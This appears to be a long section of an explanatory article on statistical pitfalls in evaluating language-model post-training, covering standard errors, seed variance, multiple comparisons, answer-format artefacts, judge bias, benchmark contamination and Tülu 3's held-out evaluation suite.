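$$\text{SE}_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{B}\sqrt{\sum_b \text{SE}_b^2}.$$

One noisy benchmark can dominate the standard error of a macro-average, because that error is calculated from the squares of the benchmarks' standard errors. A model that scores 50% on AIME, 80% on the 500 problems of MATH-500, 88% on GSM8K and 70% on the 14,000 questions of MMLU has standard errors of 9.1, 1.8, 0.9 and 0.4 points. Its macro-average has a standard error of 2.3 points, and AIME accounts for 95% of the variance. Sampling sixteen answers to each AIME question would reduce the macro-average's error to about 1.5 points. The pooled average, which MMLU dominates, has an error of only 0.4 points.

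To judge a gain, we need the standard error of the difference between two scores. If two models were tested on different questions, we would add their squared standard errors to get the square of that error. Models are usually tested on the same questions, and then it is better to compare them question by question. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right before training and 730 after. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the gain of 3 points has a standard error of 2.0 points and a 95% interval from −1.0 to +7.0. Now suppose training turned 80 wrong answers into right ones and 50 right answers into wrong ones, and the score on each of the other 870 questions stayed the same. When we compare question by question, the standard error falls to 1.1 points and the interval runs from +0.8 to +5.2.

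Pairing works because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels. Wang measured paired errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. Averaging over several answers reduces it further. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the usual test without pairing, or by 8 with it. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough.

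Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 5% of the time. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how much testing for significance can change the conclusion of a comparison. Dreadnought wins on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon wins on the third by 2.5. But only Galleon's win is significant, because it comes from 5,000 questions, while one of Dreadnought's wins comes from a small benchmark and the other from a benchmark with grouped questions.

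### Twenty runs of the same test

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores vary when only the evaluation seed, which controls how answers are sampled, changes. They ran nine open models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each on AIME 2024, on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 (another American competition) and on MATH-500. A single model's score could vary by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. They give the standard deviation as 5 to 15 points, which looks too high. In their main results, the standard deviations are mostly between 2 and 9 points over ten runs on AIME 2024, and mostly between 0.1 and 2 points over three runs on MATH-500. The range of 5 to 15 points fits the gap between a model's best and worst runs.

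Even so, rerunning a test measures only part of its error. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek R1's worked answers, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs. The formula above gives a total error of 8.3 points for a single run at that score. The rest of the error, about 6.7 points, comes from the choice of questions. The same model averaged 22.3% on AIME 2025. A new set of 30 questions could easily produce a difference of that size, though the 2025 papers may also be harder.

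Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks, which would reduce the 4.8 points to 1.5. They then retested models that other teams had built from this one by reinforcement learning. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but in the retest Open-RS2 gained 2.6 points on AIME 2024, with a standard error of 2.9 from answer sampling alone. DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points with a standard error of 2.6, and Hochlehnert and colleagues judged it the only one of these models with robust gains across the benchmarks. Most of the claimed improvements were therefore too small for the original tests to distinguish from chance. However, the retest covered only one trained model from each recipe, and adding evaluation seeds cannot show what a second training run would have produced.

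### Repeating the training run

A question-by-question test can show that one checkpoint beats another, which is enough to choose between two finished models, but not that the training method made the difference, because two runs of the same method might differ just as much. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one benchmark, the paired test found significant differences more often than expected by chance, and on another, HellaSwag, it found fewer. A training seed affects answers to many questions at once, so its effects don't average out over questions as sampling errors do.

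The remedy is to train each method several times. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a method's score across training seeds and $\Delta$ the true gain. With $n$ runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For a good chance of detecting the gain, $\Delta$ has to be at least $z_\alpha + z_\beta$ of these standard errors, which means

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

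Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for the usual 5% threshold, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the gain (the power). To detect a gain of 2 points when the standard deviation across seeds is 5 points, we need $2 \times 2.8^2 \times 25/4 = 98$ runs per method, or 196 in all. Detecting a 3-point gain takes 44 runs per method, and a 5-point gain takes 16.

The 5-point standard deviation comes from *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a record of one engineer's small-scale experiments. Verma warns that $\sigma$ has to come from separate training runs, not from the variation between checkpoints of a single run. Reducing $\sigma$ can also be more efficient than adding runs, because dividing $\sigma$ by three divides the number of runs needed by nine.

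Other teams have measured much smaller deviations. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with another method, VEPO, using three training seeds for each. On an average of six mathematics benchmarks, the seed deviations were 0.4 to 0.6 points, and VEPO led by 1.9 to 2.4 points with every seed. By the formula, two runs per method would be enough to detect a 2-point gain with that much noise. The deviation also varies by task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports fine-tuning with five seeds on older language-understanding benchmarks, where the standard deviation was about 0.3 points on one task and 4.3 on another. So 98 runs are not always needed, but a developer who has trained each method only once cannot know how much the results vary between seeds.

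With two or three runs, the formula understates the uncertainty because $\sigma$ is a very rough estimate, so the multiplier should be larger than 1.96. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares a new method with an existing one, using the same three seeds for both. The new method scored 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points higher on a 14-benchmark macro-average. The mean gain is 3.15 points with a standard error of 0.35, and the multiplier for three pairs is 4.30, so the 95% interval runs from 1.64 to 4.65. The gain is significant (p = 0.012) despite the small number of runs because it varies little between seeds. The interval treats the 14 benchmarks as fixed, so it doesn't include the error from the choice of questions.

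The number of runs needed to confirm a gain becomes prohibitive when the gain is small. *QLPO* (2026) presents a method for shortening answers, and its accuracy exceeded that of GRPO by 0.3 points on one model and 0.4 on another, with deviations across seeds of 0.4 to 0.7. Confirming gains that small would take roughly 40 runs per method. The researchers call these differences small relative to seed variation and base their claim on answer length, which fell by 27% and 49%.

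### One bad seed, several scores

A study of Greek-language models suggests that testing a single training run on many benchmarks does not average out the effects of its seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters on Greek reasoning, then repeated the run with two new seeds and the same data and settings. The models always generated the most probable next token, so their answers involved no random sampling.

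| Training seed | Overall score | Logic | Answers without the requested final line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The second run's overall score, an average of mathematics, common sense and logic, was almost 8 points below the others. Most of the drop came from logic, where it scored about 20 points lower. It was also much worse at ending its answers in the requested form, so it would probably have done worse on a separate test of instruction following too. These were SFT runs, so we can't infer from them how often reinforcement learning produces such failures.

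This discovery led the researchers to withdraw five conclusions, because every difference between data sets and recipes that they had measured from single runs was smaller than 7.7 points. Using an estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per recipe at 90% power. The standard deviation is itself very uncertain because it was estimated from only three runs, and its 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

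*SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that seed errors are correlated across benchmarks. It reports results for three question-answering methods, each trained with five seeds and tested on seven benchmarks. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.6 to 2.8 points on single benchmarks. For the seven-benchmark average it was 0.7 to 0.8 points, whereas independent errors would have given 0.4 to 0.55. This difference implies a correlation of roughly 0.25 to 0.33 between benchmarks.

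If $B$ benchmarks each have a seed deviation of $\sigma$ and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the deviation of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(B-1)\rho}{B}}.$$

As $B$ grows, this deviation approaches $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$ rather than zero. With $\sigma = 4$ and $\rho = 0.25$, it is 2.6 points for four benchmarks, 2.2 for sixteen, and would still be 2.0 for a thousand. Training the model four times and averaging the scores on the original four benchmarks would reduce the deviation to 1.3 points.

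### Many benchmarks, many chances

As with the no-regression claim, adding benchmarks raises the risk of a false alarm, and significance tests reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. If training changed nothing and a developer runs 15 independent tests at the 5% threshold, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or 54%. The developer may then mistake random variation for a gain in geography or a loss in chemistry.

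The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 15 benchmarks, each p-value must be below 0.05/15, about 0.0033, and the chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the correction to 21 comparisons between a new method and ordinary DPO. All 21 p-values were below 0.0001, and the corrected threshold was about 0.0024.

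The correction is stricter than necessary when results rise and fall together, as benchmark scores often do. The Holm–Bonferroni method gives the same protection and misses fewer real gains. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next smallest with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant, rather than the chance of any false alarm. With all of these methods, the developer has to count every comparison that could have been reported as the main result, including abandoned ones. A developer who named a single macro-average as the main test before training needs no correction for that test.

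### "Not significant" is not "no effect"

A stricter threshold makes real effects easier to miss. On a 500-question benchmark with scores near 80%, a paired difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If training lowered the true score by 4 points, the developer would have a 61% chance of detecting the loss at the ordinary threshold, but only 24% after a Bonferroni correction for 15 benchmarks. Real gains can be missed in the same way. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 variants of DPO, and a 4.1-point gain failed the corrected threshold.

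Requiring strong evidence that a score change isn't chance makes it harder for a developer to claim a gain, but easier to claim that nothing got worse. A small test, a single run and a strict correction for multiple comparisons all make it more likely that a report can truthfully state "no significant regressions", even if the training did harm.

Miller recommends working out beforehand how small a difference a benchmark could detect. In his example, the questions range evenly in difficulty, the two models' chances of answering each question correctly have a correlation of 0.5, and there is no sampling error because the scores come directly from the models' probabilities. Detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power then takes 727 questions. (Miller gives 969 because of an error in calculating the variance of the difference.) With one sampled answer per question from each model, it takes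 about 3,600 questions, more than most benchmarks contain.

A developer who claims that training did no harm has to show that the data exclude a loss large enough to matter. The test for this is called an equivalence or non-inferiority test, and its limit has to be set in advance, as it is in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Suppose the limit is a loss of 2 points and the score falls by 0.5 with a standard error of 1.2. The change is far from statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from −2.9 to +1.9, so a loss of more than 2 points remains possible. To rule out such a loss given the same 0.5-point fall, the standard error would have to be below about 0.77. At a score of 80% and with one answer per question, that takes roughly 2,700 questions on that benchmark alone.

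## How answer format, prompts and judges change the score

Repeating an evaluation doesn't remove an error that pushes every score the same way. If an extraction program can't find the answer in a model's usual layout, running ten more seeds gives a more precise estimate of the wrong score. If training changes the layout, the size of the error changes too, and the difference looks like a gain or loss in ability.

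Such errors can enter at four steps between a question and its score. The evaluation software puts the question into a prompt template, which may add instructions, worked examples and markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. The model then generates a response under settings that control its randomness and maximum length. An extractor, usually a few lines of pattern matching, picks out the final answer. Finally, a program checks that answer, or another language model judges it.

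### The same responses under two rules

The reference solutions in GSM8K end with four hash marks and a number. Evaluation software often reports both a strict score, which accepts only a number that follows the expected marker, and a flexible score, which takes the last number in the response. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 10.69% under the strict rule and 62.93% under the flexible one. The strict score looked suspect because the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family had scored 31.16% under the same rule, about three times as much.

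The study then trained the 3B model on GSM8K's training problems with several methods, including SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

| Qwen 2.5 3B on GSM8K | Strict | Flexible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting checkpoint | 10.69 | 62.93 |
| After SFT | 18.04 | 44.28 |
| After DPO | 16.45 | 42.91 |
| After SimPO | 6.90 | 40.56 |

SFT gained 7 points under one rule and lost almost 19 under the other. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, give an identity that reconciles the two results. Let $S$ be the strict score, $L$ the flexible score and $\gamma = L - S$ the gap between them. Then

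$$\Delta S = (\gamma_{\text{before}} - \gamma_{\text{after}}) + \Delta L.$$

For SFT, the gap is $26.00 - 18.65 = 7.35$. Training halved it, which more than offset the fall in the flexible score.

Flexible matching also makes mistakes. It can credit a stray number, or miss a correct answer if the model keeps writing and mentions another number afterwards. Missed answers are probably why a 7B model trained with SimPO scored 85.82% under the strict rule but only 80.97% under the flexible one. They may also explain some of the 19-point fall after SFT. At 7B, the choice of rule also changes the ranking, with SimPO first of five methods under strict matching and fourth under flexible matching.

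### Gains from learning where to put the answer

RLVR can produce the same effect, because the verifier rewards only answers it can extract. Chang and colleagues trained a 1.5B Qwen model on GSM8K and required the hash marks for a reward. The strict score rose from 11.1% to 75.4%, a gain of 64.3 points, but the flexible score rose by only 4.6. When they reworded the prompt, the untrained model's strict score rose to 54.4% and the gain from training shrank to 20.1 points. When they instead rewarded correct answers without requiring the hash marks, the strict gain fell from 62.7 points to 7.3, which is good evidence that most of the original gain came from learning to write the hash marks.

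Human annotators judged a sample of these responses and put the gain in correct answers at roughly 2 to 5 points. But the 95% interval runs from −27 to +30, so the sample can't show whether the model improved at arithmetic.

If an answer extractor misses correct answers worth 40 points from the starting checkpoint but none from the trained model, the measured gain is 40 points too large. The error is the same for every method applied to that checkpoint, so the methods keep their order but all look far more effective than they are. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported starting scores well below the official figures for the same Qwen models. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting checkpoint did when the checkpoint was measured properly.

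The problem also affects evidence that training on mathematics improves performance in other subjects. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared pretrained models with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR. One pretrained model ended its answer to a science question with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained version put the letter B inside a LaTeX box, a habit from mathematics training. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes counted only the trained model's answer. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, the measured gain was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 with Lyu's own, which reads an answer in either form. Two other public extractors gave +1.0 and −1.8 on the same responses.

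Over 46 such comparisons on three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's, so 82% of the gain with the public extractors came from a change of format. The estimate was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks for which their makers don't use them, so these figures aren't corrections to published results. For a 32B model trained with a different recipe, the format share was only about 2%, with a wide interval around it. That model's starting checkpoint already boxed nearly every answer when asked.

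### Prompts, decoding settings and token limits

The settings used to run a model affect what it writes, so they can change its score even when answers are extracted perfectly. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens. Temperature changed a model's average score by up to 15 points, and top-p by up to 8. Since they averaged over several seeds, luck in sampling is unlikely to explain the largest shifts. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. Switching between two evaluation programs made no difference to one model, but changed another's score from 22.2% to 17.7%.

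The choice of prompt can favour one side of a before-and-after comparison. In the same experiments, instruction-tuned models did best with a mathematics prompt in their own chat template and worse with no template, whereas some pretrained models may do better without one. Using a single template for both could therefore understate the starting checkpoint's performance. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best settings for each model and then fixing them across tasks. This is fair only if the developer tunes the starting checkpoint's settings as carefully as the trained model's.

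A response that the token limit cuts off before it reaches an answer is marked wrong. If a model would solve 60% of the problems but the limit cuts off a quarter of its responses, regardless of difficulty, it scores 45%. Training that reduced the cut-offs to 5% would raise the score to 57% with no improvement in reasoning. The limit can also understate the gains from training, because a model that learns to reason at greater length will hit it more often. The published AIME evaluations that Hochlehnert and colleagues list use limits ranging from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

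Verma found that the measured effect of reinforcement learning reversed when the model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering, was turned on. A 14B model's AIME 2024 score rose from 10.0% to 26.7% after reinforcement learning when thinking was off and the model always chose the most probable token. With thinking on, the score fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. The apparent gain is five extra problems out of 30, and Verma attributes most of it to answer extraction. Verma advises checking how many responses hit the length limit before trusting a score, and reporting the decoding mode with it.

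Checking the same responses with several scorers doesn't catch errors that arise before scoring. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, used five scorers, from exact matching to a 72B judge, to measure how much GRPO improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in mathematics. Pass@32 rose by 28 to 33 points under all five, and their scores for the same trained model never differed by more than 1.1 points. But the starting model scored only 61 to 65% on a mixture of GSM8K and MATH-500. With a single attempt per question, Chang and colleagues measured 77.7% for that model on GSM8K, even under strict matching, and Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 77.1% on MATH-500. The model should score higher than that with 32 attempts. Something before the scoring step, perhaps the prompt or a token limit, probably lowered the starting score and inflated the gain under all five scorers.

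### Published scores under matched conditions

Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that RLVR produces real progress but that papers often overstate it. They retested seven RLVR models with the same verifier and family of prompts, and averaged the scores from 32 single attempts. On AIME 2024, Open-RS3 fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, STILL-3 from 39.3% to 31.5%, Polaris-7B from 72.6% to 66.5% and DeepScaleR from 43.1% to 38.5%. DAPO-Qwen-32B rose slightly, from 50.0% to 51.6%. Of the 14 retested scores, eight were lower than reported and six were higher.

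A lower final score means a smaller gain only if the starting score is unchanged. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested Open-RS3, it scored 29.7% and its starting checkpoint scored 28.7%, so very little of its advantage remained.

Averaging single-attempt scores over 64 attempts gives the same expected score as using one attempt, so Tu and colleagues can't be right to blame part of the difference on papers that average 64. Their own figures average 32. Their complaint about unequal budgets is sound where a paper reports pass@k for the trained model and pass@1 for the starting checkpoint, because extra attempts raise the score without any training.

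They also show that scores depend on how missing answers are counted. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no readable answer to 2,492, while two reasoning models of the same size and family each left fewer than 80 unanswered. On the questions that all three models attempted, each was about 17% accurate. If missing answers count as wrong, the reasoning models gain from their extra guesses.

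### Judges and the length of answers

The language models that judge chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 tend to give higher scores to longer answers, even when the extra text adds little. This matters especially for preference optimisation, because people and reward models often favour longer answers too. Training can then make answers longer, which raises their scores from the judge.

AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for this with a statistical model of the judge's choices. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of each prompt, the model is

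$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\theta + \varphi\tanh(d/s)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the advantage that length doesn't explain, $d$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the typical spread of such differences, and $\varphi$ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off, so an enormously long answer gets only a limited bonus. After fitting the model, the benchmark sets $d$ to zero and calculates what the win rate would have been with answers of equal length. If a model wins 60% of comparisons with answers one spread longer than its rival's, and $\varphi$ is 0.5, its adjusted win rate is about 51%.

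Adjusting for length can overcorrect, since some answers are longer because they include more of what the user needs. It also doesn't address other biases. Tu and colleagues cite evidence that changing the order of the options or the placement of the instructions can change judged scores by as much as the gains papers report. They advise developers to check answers with a program where possible, and otherwise to measure how much such changes affect the judge's verdicts.

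A judge can also be too lenient. In Fetanat's programming tests, two judges scored the starting model above 95%, which left less than 5 points for training to gain, and the measured gains were between 0.2 and 1.4. On HumanEval, the stronger judge's scores were about 5 to 9 points higher than those from running the code. Programs that run code can also have faults. Fetanat's test program never called HumanEval's checking function, so it could pass wrong code, and Fetanat withheld the affected results. Testing a scorer on deliberately wrong answers would expose faults of this kind.

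### Format as a skill of its own

Some gains in format are real improvements, because software that uses a model's answer needs it in the requested place. If that software reads the number after four hash marks, the 3B starting checkpoint fails about nine times in ten, and the version trained with SFT is more useful despite its lower flexible score.

However, a higher strict score doesn't show that a model has become better at following formats in general. Chang and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model to put its answers in boxes, then asked it to use hash marks instead. Before this training, the model complied with the hash-mark request 95% of the time. In four of five training runs, compliance fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and nearly all the responses that ignored the request used a box. In the fifth run, compliance rose by 2.5 points. A test of format-following should therefore include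 formats that the training did not reward.

Developers can report the two skills separately by scoring the same responses under both rules and separating format errors from other errors. For the 3B model, 10.7% of responses were correct in the requested format, 52.2% were correct only under the flexible rule, and 37.1% were wrong or unreadable under both. After SFT, the shares were 18.0%, 26.2% and 55.7%, so format errors halved while other errors rose by half. This split assumes that the flexible rule accepts everything the strict rule does. A developer with the individual responses can check this and separately count the ones that hit the token limit. Lyu also recommends reporting how often the extractor finds any answer in the starting checkpoint's responses, which a developer can measure before training.

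## Benchmarks used during development and benchmarks held out

Even with a perfect scorer, a test is unfair if the benchmark has already influenced the training. Its questions may have got into the training data. The developer may have trained on the benchmark's training split (the questions its makers set aside for practice) or on new questions in the same format. Even without training on any of these, the developer may have used the benchmark scores to choose data, settings and checkpoints. Each of these can raise the score more than it improves the ability being tested.

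### Test questions in the training data

Developers who reuse each other's data can easily miss benchmark questions in it. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, trained the Tülu 2 models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference data. They found that UltraFeedback contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They therefore left TruthfulQA out of comparisons involving models trained on that data. If the preferred answers to such prompts are usually the truthful ones, DPO teaches the model what to answer even without an answer key.

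For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues searched public datasets for such overlaps. They counted a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens fell within runs of eight tokens that also appeared in a single training prompt. By this rule, the programming dataset Evol CodeAlpaca contained 71% of HumanEval, and LMSys Chat 1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, contained 47% of AlpacaEval's prompts. The team removed any dataset that overlapped with more than 2% of a held-out benchmark. If the overlap was with a development benchmark, they removed the whole dataset when the model performed about as well without it, and otherwise removed only the matching examples.

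Matching runs of tokens can catch a problem whose numbers have changed, but it rarely catches a reworded one. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model to solve it. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a later model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. Standard filters, applied together, removed only 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates and 11% of those for CodeForces, a set of contest problems. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since MBPP includes tasks like flattening a nested list, which appear in any large body of code.

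Searching by meaning can find more duplicates. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes using such a search in addition to an eight-token rule like Tülu 3's. Lambert and colleagues had also tried this, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a question that was merely similar.

Leaked questions can also raise scores on questions that did not leak, so deleting only the leaked questions from a test would not make it fair again. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark, with worked answers from a stronger model, and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. On the logic-grid puzzles of ZebraLogic, it rose by 11.5 points on the half used in training and 6.5 on the other. Related benchmarks mostly showed no gain, but they were weak comparisons because Olmo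 3 scored near chance on the one paired with MuSR, and the one paired with ZebraLogic tests science.

### Choosing by the score

A developer can overfit to a benchmark without training on anything like it. Suppose a developer tests $k$ equally good checkpoints, each score has a standard error of $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The highest score will exceed the true level by an average of

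$$c_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten checkpoints $c_k$ is 1.54. With a standard error of 1.8 points, typical of a 500-question benchmark at 80%, and a correlation of 0.5, the winner looks about 2 points better than it is. On a benchmark that played no part in the choice, the same checkpoint has no such advantage.

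The Tülu 3 team chose between training seeds in this way. Three SFT runs of the 70-billion-parameter (70B) model had average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and the team kept the best. Keeping the best run is a good way to get a strong model, and some of its lead is probably real. But its score is 1.1 points above the mean of the three runs, so it overstates what the recipe usually achieves.

The remedy is to divide the benchmarks into two sets. The developer uses the development benchmarks to guide choices and doesn't look at the held-out benchmarks until those choices are final.

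### The two-part suite of Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues built both parts around the same skills and did not look at the held-out scores while developing the models.

| Skill | Development | Held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BigBench-Hard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Programming | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench (hard subset) |
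| Instructions and chat | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Average of six tests | None |

They designed the held-out prompts separately, to resemble what users write, with plain instructions instead of long series of worked examples. They also created two of the benchmarks, IFEval-OOD and HREF. IFEval-OOD has 52 new constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, compared with 25 types in IFEval. HREF covers 11 kinds of request and mostly uses a language model as judge.

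These are the development scores of the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model after each stage:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| BigBench-Hard | 67.9 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| DROP | 61.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
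| HumanEval+ | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Macro-average | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 |

(The paper prints two sets of figures for BigBench-Hard. The table uses the lower set, so some averages elsewhere in the paper are slightly different.)

DPO added 4 points to the average, and AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 44% of that. Safety, both programming scores and BigBench-Hard fell.

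RLVR raised the average by only 0.4 points. Its training data consisted of the training splits of GSM8K and MATH and of prompts with constraints from IFEval's own list. The GSM8K prompts included the same eight worked examples as the evaluation. The increase in the average came entirely from these three benchmarks, whose scores rose by 6.3 points in total, while scores on the other nine fell by 1.6 in total.

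The team tested the 8B model every 100 training steps and chose the final checkpoint by its scores on MATH and IFEval. The gains on those two benchmarks, 1.7 and 1.3 points, are small enough that the choice of checkpoint could explain much of them. The 3.3-point gain on GSM8K is more reliable, because GSM8K was not used to choose the checkpoint and its standard error is only about 1 point. Testing on a broad development suite also helped the team reject some other runs that reached 89.4 on GSM8K or 84.8 on IFEval but tended to do worse elsewhere.

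Most of the fall in safety came from Do-Anything-Now, a set of 300 prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. The 8B model refused 88.3% of them after SFT, 69.7% after DPO and 62.0% after RLVR. Its score on XSTest, which also checks that a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, rose from 90.4 to 93.3 over the same stages, so it may have refused fewer of the Do-Anything-Now prompts partly because it became less inclined to refuse in general. The suite has no held-out safety benchmark to test whether the model also became more vulnerable to other attacks.

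RLVR did less for the 70B model, whose average rose from 75.9 to 76.0. MATH rose by 0.7 points and IFEval by 0.6, GSM8K stayed at 93.5, and safety fell by 0.7. For the 405B model, the team used only MATH's training split and stopped after 75 steps because it ran out of computing time. The average across ten benchmarks rose from 79.6 to 80.7, and MATH, which rose from 59.9 to 67.3, accounted for 70% of the total gain. Safety rose by 1.2 points, and the largest fall was 1.3 points, on HumanEval.

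### The held-out scores

Lambert and colleagues compared the stages on five of the seven held-out benchmarks, one for each skill except safety.

| Held-out benchmark | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B RLVR | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | 31.9 | 31.2 | 35.7 | 43.3 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| AGIEval English | 56.2 | 61.8 | 59.3 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 | 33.0 | 35.4 | 49.7 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
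| BigCodeBench | 11.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 12.2 | 23.0 | 21.6 |
| IFEval-OOD | 17.6 | 23.9 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 27.8 |
| Average | 29.9 | 31.9 | 32.4 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

From SFT to the final model, the held-out average rose by 2.5 points at 8B and 3.4 at 70B. The matching development benchmarks rose by 3.9 points at 8B and 2.6 at 70B. This is reasonable evidence that DPO and RLVR together improved performance beyond the benchmarks the team tracked during development.

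Nearly all of the gain comes from DPO, though. RLVR added half a point at 8B, but only because of GPQA, where the model answered 20 more of the 448 questions correctly. The average of the other four benchmarks fell by about half a point. At 70B, RLVR made almost no difference.

BigCodeBench is the clearest exception to the general improvement. Lambert and colleagues write that in reasoning and programming the later stages "still improve model performance on harder unseen evaluations". This is true of AGIEval at both sizes and of BigCodeBench at 70B, but at 8B the BigCodeBench score fell at each stage. BigCodeBench has only 148 tasks, so the fall from 11.5 to 7.4 means the model solved 11 tasks instead of 17. If it failed six tasks it had previously solved and solved no new ones, a paired test gives a p-value of 0.03. If it failed seven and solved one new one, the p-value is 0.07. HumanEval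 also fell at 8B, which makes a small real loss more plausible, but on BigCodeBench the 70B model went from 18 solved tasks to 32. These results don't show that the recipe harms programming, but the 8B results don't support the claim that it helps.

### New constraints and a LaTeX habit

The final 8B model satisfied IFEval's constraints on 82.4% of prompts, but IFEval-OOD's on only 24.3%. The gap alone doesn't measure overfitting, because the new constraints may be harder. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own post-trained version of the same pretrained model, has a similar gap (80.6% and 26.1%). Lambert and colleagues conclude that models in general overfit to IFEval.

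An experiment with the SFT data is more convincing. Part of that data was synthetic, including almost 30,000 examples covering all of IFEval's constraint types. When the team retrained the model without the synthetic data, its score dropped from 72.8 to 53.6 on IFEval but barely changed on IFEval-OOD, which tests new constraints (17.6 to 18.0). The synthetic data had therefore helped only with familiar constraints. DPO generalised better, adding 8.3 points on IFEval and 6.3 on IFEval-OOD at 8B.

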